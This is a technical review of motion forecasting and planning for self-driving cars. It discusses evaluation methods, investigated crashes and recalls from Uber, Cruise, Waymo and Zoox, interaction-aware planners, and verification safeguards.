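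A closed-loop score may be a poor measure of safety because of how it weights penalties. In another version of the test, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.5, and each penalty for slow driving multiplies it by 0.7. Two slow-driving penalties multiply the score by 0.49, which lowers it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

Eight systems are also a small sample, and they differ in their cameras, networks and training data. The same system's closed-loop score can vary by about five points between runs. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study which found that, within a single family of networks, closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell. A team that improves its own predictor step by step may therefore have more reason to trust open-loop results than someone who compares unrelated systems on a leaderboard.

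Distelzweig and colleagues found the same disagreement with nuPlan's open-loop score, which measures how closely a plan follows the human driver's. PDM-Closed scored 43 in open loop and 93 in closed loop with replayed traffic. GameFormer, a joint planner, scored 76 in open loop and 35 in closed loop. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives. If the recorded driver went ahead of a pedestrian and the planner waits for her, the plan is safe but far from the recording. The survey recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in which other road users react.

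### Testing a predictor on its own

The safety guarantee depends on the radius of the prediction regions, which depends on the predictor's large errors rather than its average error. Suppose predictor A is off by 0.3 metres in 90% of cases and by 4 metres in the rest, while predictor B is always off by 1 metre. A has the smaller average error, 0.67 metres, so it would rank higher on a leaderboard that uses that measure. But a 95% region needs a radius of 4 metres for A and only 1 metre for B, so the car can drive through gaps with B that it would have to avoid with A. Measuring coverage and radius is therefore more useful for planning than measuring average error, and engineers can still do it in an open-loop test, without a vehicle.

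Even this test applies only to the situations in the recordings. The jump in Wayformer's error in the selected scenes was typical of the networks that Bouzidi and colleagues tested, except the smallest. They suggest that these scenes are harder and that the planner's own driving may also contribute to the jump. Engineers who replace a predictor can keep the planner's proof, but they still need to test the new predictor with the planner that will use it, because the best predictor for one planner was not the best for the other.

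Such a test has to be much larger than the ones described here. To distinguish a 2% collision rate from a 4% rate reliably, engineers would need about 1,100 independent scenes for each predictor. Fifty scenes are enough to reveal a planner that collides in about one scene in eight, but not to rank predictors that each collide in one to four of the fifty. nuPlan has enough ordinary scenes, but a constant-velocity forecast is already sufficient in most of them, so the extra scenes would have to be difficult.

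None of these experiments put a real car among real people, either. Replayed traffic can make a system look worse than it is, because recorded drivers don't brake to avoid a crash, or better than it is, because recorded pedestrians don't step out when a car slows. Even in nuPlan's "reactive" traffic, pedestrians replay their recorded paths, so a perfect forecast of their movements only predicts what they did around a different car.

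## What do crashes of deployed vehicles show?

Two American agencies publish reports on what goes wrong on public roads, with real cars among real people, which the experiments lacked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and reconstructs crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety, collects recall reports, in which a company describes a safety defect and its remedy. For a robotaxi the remedy is usually a software update, which the company has often installed on every car by the time it files the report. Companies write these reports themselves and keep them short, so most of the detail here comes from one older crash for which NTSB had the car's log.

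### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 71 km/h, with a test operator behind the wheel.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a system that forecast first and planned second. The software detected objects and classified each as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then forecast their paths and changed the car's plan if one of them crossed the car's path. It based each forecast on the object's recent positions and a goal that depended on its class. It generally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It gave an object classified as "other"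 no goal, so it assumed the object would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its recent positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast | Car's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continue |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | Continue |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | Continue |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Follows the next lane | Continue |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and following the next lane | Continue |
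| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | Continue |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Follows the next lane | Continue |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Hold back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Slow gradually and sound an alert |

("Continue" includes a gentle slowdown for a turn further ahead.)

The car tracked the woman from 5.6 seconds before impact until it hit her. Perception therefore seems to have met its contract, but the predictor also needed a stable class, which the contract did not require. Each time her class changed, the software treated her as a new object with no known speed. When a class lasted long enough for the software to use her movement, it still predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it, because that was the goal it assigned to that class. The software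 could forecast a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it kept classing as a pedestrian, and it never classed her as one.

If she walked at a steady pace, even a constant-velocity forecast from her tracked positions would have put her in the car's path seconds earlier. That would have been soon enough. Uber limited emergency braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car at this speed needs about 42 metres to stop, so its last chance to stop came roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment, the forecast was of a bicycle riding along the next lane. (These distances and the impact speeds below are rough calculations from the speeds in NTSB's table.)

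The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the car began to slow gradually and hit her at 63 km/h.

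Removing the pause alone would have changed little. The permitted braking took 1.4 seconds to build up fully, longer than the time left before impact, so braking at once would have lowered the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable collision, and let the braking build up four times as fast. With those changes, braking from the same moment would have lowered the impact speed to about 37 km/h.

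Uber also changed the predictor, which now keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a test in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres, forecast that she would cross, and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. That version contained many other changes, and it classified her correctly, so the test doesn't show how much the new forecasting rule contributed.

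The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could have made up for the wrong forecast, but Uber's system switched it off. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British closed-track test with a dummy and a bicycle, a standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

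The other safeguard was the operator, who looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her distraction by her phone, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision contributed. In its findings, it described the wrong forecast as a limitation that Uber should have anticipated. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported that people sometimes crossed in the middle of the block.

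The modular design helped the investigators. The car logged its classifications, forecasts and plans separately, so they could establish that the sensors had worked and see which forecast each plan was based on. But the fault also arose at the boundary between modules, where a change in one module's output erased information the other needed.

### A folded bus and a backwards truck

In March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus had two sections joined by a hinge. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software treated the hidden front as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. The bus was actually slowing down, and the car braked too late.

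Cruise blames the crash on its software's prediction of how articulated vehicles move. A software release ten weeks earlier had introduced the fault. Cruise updated its cars two days after the crash, and the recall covered 300 of them. Cruise says the new software would not repeat the mistake but does not explain what it changed.

That December in Phoenix, a tow truck in the central turning lane was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the lane beside it. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect forecast of the towed vehicle's motion. Waymo doesn't say what the forecast was, but a towed vehicle normally follows the one in front,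 so the software may have forecast that the pickup would move out of the lane. The recall covered 444 vehicles. Waymo began installing an update nine days after the collisions but doesn't describe what it changed.

In both cases the software probably applied an assumption that is nearly always right, either that the back of a bus follows its front or that a towed vehicle follows its tow truck. Calibration recordings may contain no pickup towed at an angle.

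The second Phoenix collision also shows how a fleet differs from a population of human drivers. If one person misjudges an unusual tow, the next driver will probably judge it independently, but two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake. The two collisions are therefore evidence of one fault, and they are weak evidence of how common such faults are.

In both cases the obstacle was directly ahead and partly or wholly in the car's lane. Neither company mentions a separate check that brakes for anything physically in the way, regardless of the forecast. Such a check may have existed and failed to act in time, but the recall reports don't contain enough information to tell.

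### Committing to one future

Another Cruise car crashed in June 2022 while turning left across oncoming traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), an oncoming car was travelling at about 64 km/h in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 40 km/h. Cruise's software forecast that the other driver would turn right, into the path of the Cruise car. A safety feature called the reflexive planner therefore braked hard, stopping the Cruise car in the junction. The other driver left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

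This crash is an example of the wrong-mode problem. Stopping was right if the other driver turned, but it left the car in the way if the driver went straight. Cruise argues that its software chose the lesser risk given what it knew, and the police report found the other driver most at fault. The emergency feature could not make up for the wrong forecast because it relied on that forecast. The other driver may also have swerved because a car had stopped ahead. If so, the plan helped make its own forecast wrong, but Cruise doesn't discuss this possibility.

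Cruise stopped making these left turns, then released software with better forecasting and gradually resumed them. The recall covered 80 vehicles. Cruise counted one such crash in more than 123,560 of these turns. Because this estimate rests on a single crash, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 26,000.

In April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. Above 40 miles per hour (64 km/h), the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep moving into the lane. It then planned its path based on that prediction and could not correct course in time.

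Here the software predicted a hazard that never came, and the car still crashed. Zoox doesn't describe the path its car chose, but any path that is safe only if the other car keeps moving becomes dangerous if that car stops. A valid prediction region would have had to cover both possibilities, and a contingency plan would have kept a response to each. Zoox's report doesn't mention a prediction region or a contingency plan.

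Speed made the error harder to correct, since a car needs almost twice as far to stop from 64 km/h as from 48. Zoox found the cause within three days and ran simulations to check that the fault arose only above 64 km/h. It resumed driverless service on slower roads while it tested the update, which eventually reached all 270 vehicles. This is good evidence that a visible forecast makes faults quick to trace, although none of these filings allows a comparison with a system without a separate forecast.

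### A new predictor and an old rule

Waymo's school-bus recall is the most useful case for judging the argument that engineers can replace one module without re-examining the others. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

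Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The planner already had a rule to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, but the behaviour appeared only with the new release. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

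Waymo fixed the planner's priorities instead of undoing the change to the predictor. Its cars no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. The update reached all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

As far as anyone knows, a proof that the planner keeps its distance from everyone would have held throughout, but the cars broke a traffic law that such a proof does not cover. Waymo does not say that the new predictor's forecasts got worse, so they may even have been more accurate on average. In that case, an open-loop test of the predictor would have given engineers a reason to release it. Only a test with the planner in the loop and a school bus in the scene could have revealed the problem.

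NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew of came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one case in Austin, Texas, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA has not established what caused the later incidents, so nobody can yet attribute them to forecasting.

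### Incidents without a forecast in the record

At least one of the later incidents had another cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers. An outside observer counting such incidents would have grouped this one with the mistake from the autumn, even though the wrong answer came from a person.

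Eleven days later, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car, travelling at 27 km/h, braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries. NTSB's preliminary account does not mention forecasting, and it is still unclear whether the software allowed for a child it could not yet see. NTSB and NHTSA are still investigating.

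Several other recalls concern faults in perception, planning or what happens after a crash, and a perfect forecast of other road users would probably have prevented few of these faults. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covers software that could lose track of a person lying beside a stationary car. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), from November of that year, covers the subsystem that detects a collision after it has happened. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that slowed for flooded lanes without stopping. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove into motorway construction zones, which Waymo blames on wrong priorities, a failure to recognise the zone, or both.

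### What the rates can add

Recall reports describe failures but almost never give the total number of drives or miles. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That comparison depends on whether the human drivers were on similar streets at similar times and whether both sides counted minor injuries in the same way. A large advantage in injury crashes would still be compatible with the recalls, because a fleet can hit far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do and also make errors that people rarely make, such as hitting the same towed pickup twice in a few minutes.

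Deployed vehicles have now driven enough miles to support some conclusions about injuries, but fewer about deaths. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, it noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, as a round figure, an equally dangerous fleet would have a 37% chance of driving its first 100 million miles without a death. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death before engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers.

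Those miles also cover many versions of the software. Cruise's bus fault was on the road for ten weeks and Waymo's school-bus fault for less than three months. Even an excellent record up to August 2025 could not have revealed a fault in a predictor introduced that month. Failures in rare situations are also hard to see in the total. Waymo's 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or one per 1.2 million miles at the mileage rate NHTSA gives. But few of those miles were near a stopped school bus, so the useful figure would be the share of such encounters that went wrong.

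Even a perfectly measured crash rate reflects the whole operation, including sensors, emergency checks, remote staff and the choice of streets, so it cannot isolate the effect of forecasting first and planning second. Waymo has not said whether its forecasts depend on the car's candidate plans, so neither its low crash rate nor its recalls can be confidently attributed to separating forecasting from planning. Of the systems discussed here, only Uber's is described in enough detail to classify, and that was a test version from 2018.

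The recalls show that the failures described in earlier sections also happen outside simulators. Wrong forecasts have reached the planner and led to collisions in cars from four companies, although investigators found other contributing causes in the Tempe crash. The recalls also give engineers specific cases to test, such as an object whose class changes, a vehicle whose front section is hidden, or a new predictor paired with an old planner.

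Crashes of deployed vehicles are a poor basis for comparing designs, because a company can blame a crash on a forecast only if its software produces forecasts that people can read. If the Tempe car had used a single network from camera to steering, the investigators might have concluded only that it failed to respond to a pedestrian. Counting the crashes blamed on forecasts will therefore make modular systems look worse than single networks, even if both crash equally often.

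## Is it safer to forecast and plan together?

Crash reports cannot show whether a joint planner would have done better in the same situation. The evidence on joint planning comes from simulators, recorded traffic and reasoning about how people react to a car.

Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning Automated Driving Systems*, a revised version of their earlier review, sort driving systems by what depends on what:

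| Name in the review | How it works | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human leader | Forecasts the others, then plans (forecast-then-plan) | Waits too long |
| Robot leader | Lists candidate plans, forecasts the others' response to each, picks the best | Expects others to give way |
| Joint optimisation | Computes one best scenario for everybody, including the ego vehicle | Others may not follow the scenario |
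| Co-leader | Plans its own next moves for each of several possible responses | Needs a lot of computation |
| Implicit | One network maps its input to a motion, with no separate forecast | Hard to inspect |

### A left turn across traffic

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left. An oncoming car is 40 metres from the point where their paths cross and is travelling at 10 metres per second. If the ego vehicle turns, it will block the oncoming lane from 3 to 4.5 seconds from now. If the oncoming driver holds her speed, she arrives after 4 seconds and the cars collide. If she starts to brake gently after one second, at 1.5 metres per second squared, she arrives after about 5.6 seconds, when the lane has been clear for a second. (The figures are invented.)

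Most drivers hold their speed when they pass a car that is waiting to turn. A forecast-then-plan system might therefore give an oncoming car a weight of 0.9 for "holds speed" and 0.1 for "brakes". Turning at those odds is too risky, so the ego vehicle waits. In heavy traffic, each following car gets the same forecast, and the ego vehicle keeps waiting.

A robot-leader system computes a separate forecast for each candidate plan. For "wait" the weights might stay the same, but for "turn" the weight of "brakes" might rise to 0.95, because the oncoming driver has nearly always braked in recordings of completed turns. If the planner accepts a 5% risk, the car turns.

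In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, a paper mostly from Waymo, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) asked, "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" They trained a network on 19 million recorded driving scenes. In 95% of the training cases, the network received one vehicle's full recorded future as an extra input while it learned to forecast the others. The extra input reduced the network's average error, weighted by the probability of each predicted trajectory, from 3.49 metres to 3.14, a 10% drop.

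### Why the forecast promises too much

That improvement is real, but a planner can easily use it incorrectly. In each of 1,000 hypothetical recordings of the left turn, a human driver edges forward for a second, watches the oncoming car, and then either finishes the turn or stops.

| Oncoming driver | Turning driver finished | Turning driver stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked | 570 | 30 | 600 |
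| Held speed | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Of the 600 drivers who finished the turn, 570 (95%) did so in front of someone who braked, and a network that learns from complete trajectories will learn this figure. But the human drivers finished the turn because the other driver had braked. A car that commits to the turn in advance meets all 1,000 oncoming drivers, and only 600 of them brake after seeing a car edge forward. The network therefore forecasts a 5% risk when the actual risk is 40%. Some of the other 400 would still brake once they saw the car keep coming, but they would have to brake hard.

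Statisticians call this the difference between observing and intervening, and write it as

P(brakes | turn) = 0.95, but P(brakes | do(turn)) = 0.60.

In causal notation, "do" means that an action was fixed in advance and did not depend on how the situation developed. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that a planner needs probabilities for actions fixed in this way, but plan-conditioned predictors learn probabilities for actions that depended on the situation. In their example, a robot car plans to force its way into a roundabout. The conditioned forecast gives a 100% chance that the human driver will yield, but the true chance is 70%.

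They tested the argument with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths crossed. A standard driver model with random variation controlled the "human" car, which started at 8 metres per second. The robot car started at 5 metres per second and accelerated hard to 10, so that both would arrive after about 1.8 seconds if the human car kept its speed. In the conditioned forecast, the human car always yielded and the cars never collided. When the robot car carried out the plan, the human car sometimes didn't yield, and some runs ended in a collision. Even when it did yield, it began to slow much later than forecast.

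Tang and colleagues then looked for the same fault in a published predictor, Trajectron++, using the nuScenes recordings. They split the ego vehicle's recorded six-second future into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast of other vehicles over the first two seconds. The ego vehicle's motion in seconds three to six can't affect where other vehicles were before then, yet it accounted for about 40% of the improvement in the forecast end position. The network was inferring the other vehicles' earlier motion from the ego vehicle's later motion.

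The whole improvement was only about 6 centimetres, probably because most recorded vehicles hardly interact. No car drove using these forecasts either, so the test shows that the fault exists in a real predictor but not how much harm it does. It also shows that ordinary accuracy scores can favour the faulty version. When scored on the probability assigned to the true path, that version beat a predictor without the plan by 13.4%. A corrected version beat it by only 4.8%, so a leaderboard based on that measure would rank the faulty version first.

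The correction is to let the forecast for each moment use only the part of the plan that the ego vehicle will have carried out by then. In the left turn, the ego vehicle has only edged forward when the oncoming driver decides, so the forecast becomes 60%. Chen, Karkus and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models*, call this condition causal consistency and point out that a network violates it if it reads the whole plan at once.

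Even 60% may be too high, because human drivers don't edge forward at random. They may have done so when the other driver flashed her headlights or looked hesitant, which the recording doesn't include. A car that edges forward at every opportunity would meet less cooperative drivers. Chen and colleagues' training method could also make the forecasts too optimistic. They varied the ego vehicle's recorded path to show the network different plans, but kept the other drivers' recorded reactions as the right answer, because nobody knows how those drivers would have reacted to the new paths. They also penalised forecasts in which another vehicle hit the ego vehicle, so the network may learn to predict that people always get out of the way.

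### Leaving room for a refusal

An overstated forecast is dangerous mainly when the car commits to it. The simulations by Rhinehart and colleagues, described earlier, included a joint-optimisation planner that chose the other driver's path as well as its own. It had a near-collision whenever the other driver refused to yield. Tests of overtaking and right turns gave similar results to those of left turns. The contingency planner finished quickly and without a near-collision in 27 of 30 runs of each, while the joint-optimisation planner did so in 12 overtaking runs and 9 right turns. The planner with a fixed path and no model of the other driver's reaction reached its goal in every run, but never quickly enough to meet this standard.

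Rhinehart and colleagues distinguish passive contingency planning, which prepares for several futures, from active contingency planning, which also accounts for the car's influence on them. Suppose a car trying to turn receives a penalty of 1,000 for a collision, 12 for edging forward and then having to stop, 10 for waiting for the next gap, and 0 for completing the turn. If the car edges forward, the oncoming driver brakes in 60% of cases.

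- Committing to the turn costs 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 on average.
- Waiting costs 10.
- Edging forward and then deciding costs 0.4 × 12 = 4.8.

The active planner edges forward. A passive planner would wait, because it would use the fixed forecast, in which only 10% brake, and calculate 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 for edging forward.

If the active planner uses the inflated 95%, committing has a cost of 50 and edging forward has a cost of 0.6, so it still edges forward and still stops if the other driver keeps coming. The badly wrong forecast delays the car by a few seconds instead of causing a crash. This works only while the car can still stop outside the oncoming lane.

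Chen and colleagues' planner, a co-leader type, does this calculation for whole scenes. It builds a tree of the ego vehicle's possible moves and, for each move, a tree of possible responses from everyone nearby. Then it works backwards from the last stage, choosing the best move for each response and averaging over the responses. In their example, the ego vehicle is trying to pass a car that might cut in. It nudges forward, watches the other car, and then either passes or brakes.

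Such trees grow quickly. With four moves and four responses at each stage, there are 16 combinations after one stage, 256 after two and 4,096 after three. Chen and colleagues used only two stages, but one of their predictors still took 2.6 seconds to produce the conditioned forecasts, compared with 0.15 seconds without conditioning. They expect better-written code to cut this time sharply. That speedup is needed because a car travelling at 13 metres per second covers 34 metres in 2.6 seconds.

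### Reasoning about what the other driver wants

Game-theoretic planners don't learn reactions only from recordings. They also work out what the other driver would do if she wanted to make progress without a collision. The BIBeR planner, which Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, describe, starts with an ordinary forecast of five modes per agent and up to 128 candidate plans for the ego vehicle. It then goes round the road users ten times. Each time, it raises the weight of an agent's better options, given what everybody else currently seems likely to do:

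new weight = old weight × e^(cR),

where *R* is the reward for that option and *c* is a confidence between 0 and 1. The process approaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody would gain by changing course alone.

Suppose "holds speed" has a weight of 0.7 and a reward of −2, because it leads to a collision with the turning car, and "brakes" has a weight of 0.3 and a reward of −0.5, because it loses a little time. One round raises the probability of "brakes" from 30% to 66% with full confidence, but only to 37% with a confidence of 0.2.

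BIBeR raises its confidence in a driver who moves as the reweighted forecast predicted. If the original forecast fits better, it lowers that confidence and falls back towards forecast-then-plan. In simulations, this improved the time-to-collision score, most of all in dense lane changes. It is a sensible safeguard, but it needs some observed behaviour. A driver looking at her phone isn't reacting to the planner's car, and the planner may not detect this until she fails to brake.

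### Fewer crashes or more progress?

Chen and colleagues ran their planner in 100 simulated scenes with three predictors. The table shows the percentage of time steps in which the ego vehicle was in a collision:

| Predictor | Tree, conditioned forecasts | Tree, unconditioned forecasts | One path for all futures | One path for the likeliest future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasterized | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.23 |
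| PredictionNet | 1.02 | 0.63 | 1.34 | 1.60 |
| Agentformer | 0.97 | 1.30 | 1.08 | 2.52 |

With conditioned forecasts, the tree planner did better than either single-path planner for all three predictors. Conditioning helped with two predictors and hurt with the third, although the car travelled at least as far with all three. In this test, then, being able to change course later improved safety more reliably than forecasting how others would react. But with a variant of Agentformer whose forecasts were inconsistent from one cycle to the next, the tree planner had nearly four times the collision time of the better single-path planner.

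A newer planner gives a similar result. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) keep a separate predictor but run it once for each of five candidate manoeuvres. The predictor generates everyone's motion in half-second steps, and the planner overwrites the ego vehicle's steps with its own plan. The paper calls this conditioning, but it is an intervention in Tang and colleagues' sense, because each step depends only on earlier ones. The planner then adjusts each manoeuvre using the forecast made for it.

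In 30 simulated lane changes, conditioned forecasts raised the driving score by 4.4 points over unconditioned ones. The whole gain came from progress, because the car had no at-fault collisions and a perfect time-to-collision score with both. On a broader set of difficult scenes, the unconditioned forecasts did very slightly better. *INTERACT* also shows that a conditioned forecast becomes unreliable when the planner moves too far from the manoeuvre the predictor assumed, for example by turning a gentle merge into a sharper one. A penalty normally keeps each adjusted plan close to that manoeuvre. Without the penalty, the car made more progress, but its time-to-collision score fell by more than 6 points on both sets of scenes.

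*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes planners with plan-conditioned forecasts as more assertive than forecast-then-plan ones. That fits both experiments. An assertive car is safer when hesitating is the hazard, as with the frozen robot, and more dangerous when it has wrongly predicted what someone will do.

### Testing reactions that nobody recorded

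A joint planner relies on a forecast for each plan it considers, but a recording can test only the forecast for the plan that was carried out. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that benchmarks typically evaluate only forecasts made without the ego vehicle's plan. Tang and colleagues propose also checking that the later part of a plan has only a limited influence on earlier forecasts. Passing this check rules out one known fault, but the predictor's forecasts for unrecorded plans could still be wrong.

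The clean way to learn how people respond to a car edging forward would be an experiment in which the car chooses at random whether to do so. The results would then not depend on a human driver's judgement about when it will work. Tang and colleagues call such real-world experiments expensive and dangerous. A slow car at a quiet junction might do it safely, but the results would be little help in predicting how people respond at a fast merge.

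Most tests therefore use simulated people, and the result depends on who simulates them. BIBeR's results show how much. Its designers compared it with a planner that draws on the same candidate plans but assumes that everyone keeps a constant velocity. In lane changes among cars that followed a simple rule for keeping their distance, the constant-velocity planner scored 84 and BIBeR 81. Among cars controlled by a network trained on human driving, the scores were 63 and 70. The order reversed although neither planner had changed. (A version of BIBeR that first discarded plans using constant-velocity forecasts scored 85 in the rule-based traffic.)

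Distelzweig and colleagues consider the learned traffic more realistic, and it probably is. But its simulated drivers were trained on the same kind of recordings as the planners' predictors, so both may be wrong in the same way about how readily people yield. In the extreme case, if a team used one network both to forecast reactions and to simulate them, the planner's forecasts would be nearly perfect in every test, whether or not real people behave that way. Hagedorn and colleagues found no prominent large-scale benchmark for interactive behaviour, and recorded datasets contain few lane changes or unprotected turns.

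Planning after forecasting often assumes that people ignore the car's plan. A joint planner instead models how they respond, which is closer to the truth but harder to check. The older assumption fails more mildly in the left turn, because a car that underestimates its influence on others waits. The failure is not mild at a kerb, where a pedestrian steps out because the car has slowed.

### Forecasts inside a single network

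Engineers can check a single-network system's forecast only if they can find one inside the network. The probing experiments by Jeon and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that they sometimes can. Altering the internal forecast of another vehicle changed the plan in roughly six out of ten cases. One of the three networks tested was SMART, which *INTERACT* also uses as its predictor.

The experiments also give reasons not to build a safety case on such forecasts. The probes identified only which square, 12.5 metres wide, a vehicle would be in. Many prediction regions with a radius of 1.8 metres would fit inside one of these squares, so the probes' output is too coarse for a planner's contract. The networks also depended on other vehicles in ways that make no sense as forecasting. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles, the car left the road more often and made less progress,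 although an empty road should be easier. More training data reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The researchers suspect that the networks had learned to rely on traffic, which was nearly always present in the recordings.

An engineer who reads such a forecast therefore gets only a rough idea of what the network predicts, and can't rule out that the car's steering is based on something else.

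### What Motional and GM say

Companies mostly describe the choice as one between separate modules and learning from data, and say little about whether forecasts should depend on the plan. In *Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning*, Hu (2025), an engineer at the robotaxi company Motional, explains why the company is replacing a pipeline that forecast first and then planned with hand-written rules. Hu credits the old design with "modularity, interpretability and structured debugging", but objects that each module throws away information, small errors grow on their way to the planner, and rules conflict in unforeseen ways as more are added.

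Motional's new planner shares a network with its predictor. The network proposes trajectories for the ego vehicle, a separate optimiser adds more, and a ranking model chooses among them by safety, comfort and resemblance to human driving. Motional first trained forecasting and planning separately, then together. Hu reports that training them together improved performance further, but gives no figures and doesn't say whether the forecast of an oncoming car changes with the trajectory being considered. Training the two together addresses the lost information, but it isn't enough for the left turn, because a network can learn both tasks together and still produce one fixed forecast.

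General Motors describes a system that combines modular and end-to-end designs. Agarwal (2026), who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, writes in *Compound AI* that modular systems are "safe and certifiable" but extend poorly to new places and rare situations. Agarwal says a single network from sensors to trajectory scales with data but is hard to inspect, validate and assure. GM trains a shared network end to end and adds separate outputs that people can read, such as a map and the tracks of nearby objects. The part that generates the trajectory receives both these outputs and the network's internal signals. Guardrails then check the trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins.

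Neither company's statement includes crash rates or a comparison with its previous system, so the statements are evidence of what engineers prefer, not of what is safer. GM's design would let engineers check perception much as they do in a modular system, but Agarwal's examples of readable outputs don't include forecasts. A guardrail that enforces a margin around a moving car must still assume where that car will be in two seconds, and Agarwal doesn't say where that assumption comes from.

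## What can catch a wrong forecast in time?

Any check on a planned trajectory has to assume something about where other people will be. If that assumption comes from the predictor, one wrong forecast misleads both the planner and the check. This happened in Cruise's left-turn crash, where the emergency feature stopped the car because of a predicted turn that never happened. Several safeguards base the assumption on other sources, such as traffic law, the limits of how people can move, or the predictor's recent errors.

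### Everywhere she could be

Online verification checks each plan while the car is driving. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tested an early version on a car at Carnegie Mellon University. For each agent, the software computes a reachable set, which contains every position the agent could occupy at a given time within stated limits on speed and acceleration. A plan that stays clear of all the sets can't hit anyone who keeps within those limits, even if the forecast is wrong.

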